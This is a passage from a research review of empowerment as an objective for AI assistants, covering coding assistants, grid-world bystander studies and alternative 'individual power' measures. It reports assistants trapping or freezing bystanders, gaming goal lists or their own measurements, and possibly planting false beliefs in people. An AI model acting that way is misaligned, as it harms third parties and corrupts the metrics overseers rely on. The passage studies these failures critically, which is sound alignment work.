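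The last row uses a stand-in for empowerment that is much faster to compute. The assistant simulates random actions from the present state and measures the variance of the final states. Du and colleagues say this relies on noise being small and about equal everywhere. Even without noise, it can rank situations differently from empowerment. Suppose a person can reach only the two ends of a track two metres long. The variance is 1, and empowerment is one bit. If the person can also stop at seven evenly spaced points between the ends, empowerment rises to 3.17 bits but the variance falls to 0.42. An assistant maximising the variance would therefore prefer the first situation, where the person has fewer places to stop.

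It was still good enough to help real people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant shared the controls with the player and overrode a command only if it rated that command clearly worse than the best one. It learned to stabilise the craft, and players landed successfully more often.

### Rewarding the influence people already use

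Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, switched from potential to effective empowerment. Their assistant maximises

I(A₀; S₊ | s₀) + g·I(A₁; S₊ | s₁) + g²·I(A₂; S₊ | s₂) + …

where Aₜ is the person's action at step t, S₊ is the state at a random later time, and the person chooses actions in their usual way. The assistant can therefore estimate its objective from behaviour it observes. It also gets no credit for opening up places that the person never tries to reach.

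A neural network made the method practical in larger worlds. It learns which later states tend to follow from each action, and the assistant's reward comes from those predictions. Myers and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones in harder versions of the blocked grid and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

They also prove that, over a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person follows a particular probabilistic rule that favours better actions, that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and that every state is reachable. The result depends heavily on the even spread, as does the guarantee for an agent's own rewards.

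A person's effective empowerment can also rise because they are confused. Suppose someone at a fork always wants to go to the left-hand town, and a signpost shows the way. They always turn left, so their action carries no information and the score is zero. If the assistant removes the signpost, they have to guess. Their turn still determines which town they reach, but it is now unpredictable, so the score rises to one bit, even though their chance of reaching the town they want falls from 100 to 50 percent.

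### Finishing only the predictable code

The most realistic test so far is a programming assistant. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common complaint about such tools, that programmers accept a large block of suggested code and then have to fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The paper's method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

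The method uses finished programs as training data. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the actual continuation at each possible length. It then picks the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold, 2^(−η), and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that text. Nobody has to rate suggestions or say what the program is for.

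The link to empowerment is an inequality. The information that the programmer's next token (a word or part of a word) carries about the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

If the next token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence, so the assistant may as well do it. But the inequality doesn't show that hard-to-predict text matters. A variable's name, for example, can be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. Empower therefore saves people from typing text that can't matter much, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining decisions are important.

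Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with a language model, Gemma-3-27B, playing the programmer. With the threshold at about 80 percent, Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192 percent on average compared with a baseline fine-tuned without the probability rule. Gemma had also written the training programs, which could have helped, but Empower still beat the baselines when a different model played the programmer.

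Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each participant worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same underlying model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
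| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). Eleven of the 18 also found its suggestions more relevant, but that split could easily be due to chance. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports the preference and acceptance results but not the simulated gain.

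The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less, but it is weaker evidence that empowerment was the reason. The comparison assistant had no fine-tuning, so the study can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of training. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulation, at 2⁻⁴ or about 6 percent, which a 20-token suggestion meets if each token is about 87 percent likely. The results cover what people preferred and kept, not whether they solved more problems.

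### How success, revealed goals and influence fit together

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed that a high empowerment score guarantees nothing about a person's ability to get what they want, although there is a guarantee in the opposite direction.

They compare empowerment with individual power, which Heitzig and Potham had introduced in August. It starts from a list of goals the person might have. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is

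log₂ of the sum over goals of C(g)^ζ

where the exponent ζ sets how much reliable success counts for. A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits.

The two measures meet in a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the goal as equally likely to be any on the list, and assume that no sequence of states satisfies two goals at once. Then

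floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to states ≤ empowerment

To derive the lower bound, suppose an observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. That guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and Fano's inequality converts the success rate into a minimum number of bits. With two goals and a success rate of 90 percent for each, the lower bound is 0.53 bits. The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The last holds because empowerment, here the closed-loop version that counts whole trajectories, is a maximum over all behaviour, including the person's actual behaviour.

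Someone who can reliably attain many different goals must have a lot of empowerment, but neither of the converses one might hope for is true.

#### The toggle board

Suppose a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A control panel has a button for each goal and seven switches that do nothing useful. The assistant can make either the buttons or the switches work, but not both.

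If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or none at each of the three steps. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. If the buttons work, the person can go to one of four goals at any of the three steps, or never go, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore turns on the switches and leaves the person unable to reach any of their goals.

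| What works | Empowerment, whole trajectory | Empowerment, final state only | Goal revelation | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Goal buttons | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 2 bits | All four |

The third column shows that the preference for the switches doesn't come from counting trajectories. Three steps can lead to 64 different switch positions but only five final states on the other panel, so an assistant using the original definition would choose the switches too.

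Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the assistant chooses the switches whenever they outnumber the goals. They expect this to be usual, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the world. Someone may care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies. More control over the dust wouldn't help that person, just as more control doesn't help an agent whose rewards don't depend on what it controls.

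Effective empowerment can avoid this mistake. A person who keeps pressing a dead goal button changes nothing and scores zero, while a person with four equally likely goals and working buttons scores two bits. But this only works if the person ignores the switches. If they start flipping them at random out of boredom, their actions can carry up to 9 bits, and the useless panel can again score higher than the working buttons.

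#### The scrambled interface

Measuring how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal doesn't solve the problem either. For example, a lift might have one button for the roof and one for the basement. It goes to the chosen floor 90 percent of the time and otherwise stays where it is. An observer who sees it arrive knows which floor the person wanted, so if both goals are equally likely, the goal revelation is 0.9 bit.

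If the wires are swapped and the person presses the same buttons as before, the lift goes to the basement whenever they want the roof. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal, so the revelation is still 0.9 bit, but the success rate has dropped from 90 percent to zero. Mutual information depends on whether different goals lead to different results, not on whether the person gets the result they wanted. An assistant that maximises mutual information therefore has no reason to prefer the correctly wired lift.

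In a real lift, people would soon learn to press the other button. The problem matters more when they have only one attempt or too many controls to relearn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan had seen the same problem with rearranged keyboard controls in 2022. To address it, Reddy and colleagues also rewarded consistent commands, assuming that people press keys less consistently when an interface confuses them. Individual power doesn't depend on this assumption, because it falls as soon as people succeed less often.

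#### How often the measures disagree

Both examples were designed to make the measures conflict, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in the 50,000 random states described earlier, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50 states each. The quantities kept the same order in every state. On average, goal revelation was 85 percent of empowerment, and the floor was 55 percent of goal revelation.

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 percent of environments, and revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8 percent. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would pick the same best state only 2 percent of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the observed agreement to a coin flip. The state with the most revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment, so the two measures were close even when they picked different states.

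Empowerment is a fairly good guide in worlds like these. But the simulation left out both ways it fails, because every outcome was one of the person's possible goals and nothing was scrambled.

#### Checking a deployed assistant

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that someone could estimate from records of real use. It needs the share of sessions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, P, and the average number of listed goals that a session satisfied, intended or not. Dividing the second figure by the number of goals gives q, the chance of satisfying a goal by accident. Goal revelation is then at least

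P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

With four goals, a success rate of 90 percent and an average of one goal met per session, the formula gives 1.37 bits out of a possible two. It can give a positive number even when people do worse than chance, so P must be checked to be above q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the measure for monitoring but not for training, because an assistant rewarded according to its own measurement has a reason to corrupt it.

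### When helping one person costs another

The cases so far involve one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They generated 400 grid worlds of 5 by 5 cells, in which a user and a bystander each walk to their own goals while an assistant moves boxes. In each world they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's goal. The table shows how often each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

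| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Some built a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them wouldn't have helped the user.

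In the last row, the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user. The empowerment maximiser had less reason to freeze them, probably because it already assumed the bystander would wander at random when it calculated empowerment. More capable assistants therefore didn't always do more harm, and maximising the user's empowerment did less harm than pursuing the user's goal.

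The figures depend heavily on the set-up. Yang and colleagues put the people and boxes in cramped spaces where they easily get in one another's way. They estimated empowerment from how much a person's first move affects their own position three steps later, with everyone moving at random after that first move. Because they compared the assistant with a random one, leaving a trapped bystander alone counts as harm, since random moves might have freed them. The rates count every world in which the bystander lost something, however little. The study shows that an assistant can harm bystanders without being hostile to them, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

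An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these, and the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached their goal less often. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

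### Scoring attainable goals instead

Heitzig and Potham propose that the assistant maximise individual power, which gives the right results in the earlier examples. With the four goals on the list, the working buttons score two bits, while the toggle board gets the lowest possible score because the person has no chance of reaching any of them. Swapping the wires of the lift also drastically lowers the person's score.

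They set the exponent ζ above 1, and suggest 2, so that reliable success counts for more. Two certain goals are then worth one bit, while four goals that the person attains half the time are worth zero. This also limits how many options the assistant offers. Suppose that β measures how strongly a person's choices favour the option they want, and that they pick it from a menu of k with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). The best menu has about

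(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19. An assistant that maximises empowerment would offer as many as it could, because the channel capacity takes no account of mistakes. But 19 is still a generous menu, from which the person would pick the option they wanted only 53 percent of the time.

An assistant that allows for a person's mistakes also has a reason to check an order. If the person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and values a goal 1 percent less for each step of delay, asking for confirmation once raises the discounted chance of success from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly.

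For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores as

−log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose a user and a bystander each have one bit, and the assistant could give the user ten bits by taking the bystander's only one. Adding the two scores, as in Yang and colleagues' remedy, would favour this, because the total rises from 2 to 10. With ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's score falls from zero to just below zero, and no gain for the user, however large, could make up for the loss.

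These advantages come from information that empowerment doesn't use. The assistant needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal, including their mistakes and what they expect others to do. If the model is too optimistic, the score will be too high. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to attain. Their predictions come from proofs about small examples and from informal argument, not from experiments with a trained assistant.

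The assistant also needs a list of goals, and the score depends on how someone divides them. Suppose a list contains leaving the building, phoning a friend, getting a meal and hearing each of 100 songs. A locked room with a jukebox scores 6.64 bits, while an open door, a telephone and a kitchen score 1.58. If hearing any song counts as one goal, the locked room scores zero. An assistant that can influence its own list could raise its score by adding easy goals instead of helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that a robot can game the choice in this way, and Heitzig and Potham worry about "wishful thinking" in both the list and the model of the person.

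Heitzig and Potham consider removing the choice of goals by making every possible state a goal. Nobody can then pad the list of goals, but the assistant again treats every difference between states as something the person might care about. On the toggle board, each of the 64 settings of the switches becomes a goal the person can reach with certainty. Without discounting, the useless switches score 6 bits and the working buttons 2.32, the same as under the original definition of empowerment.
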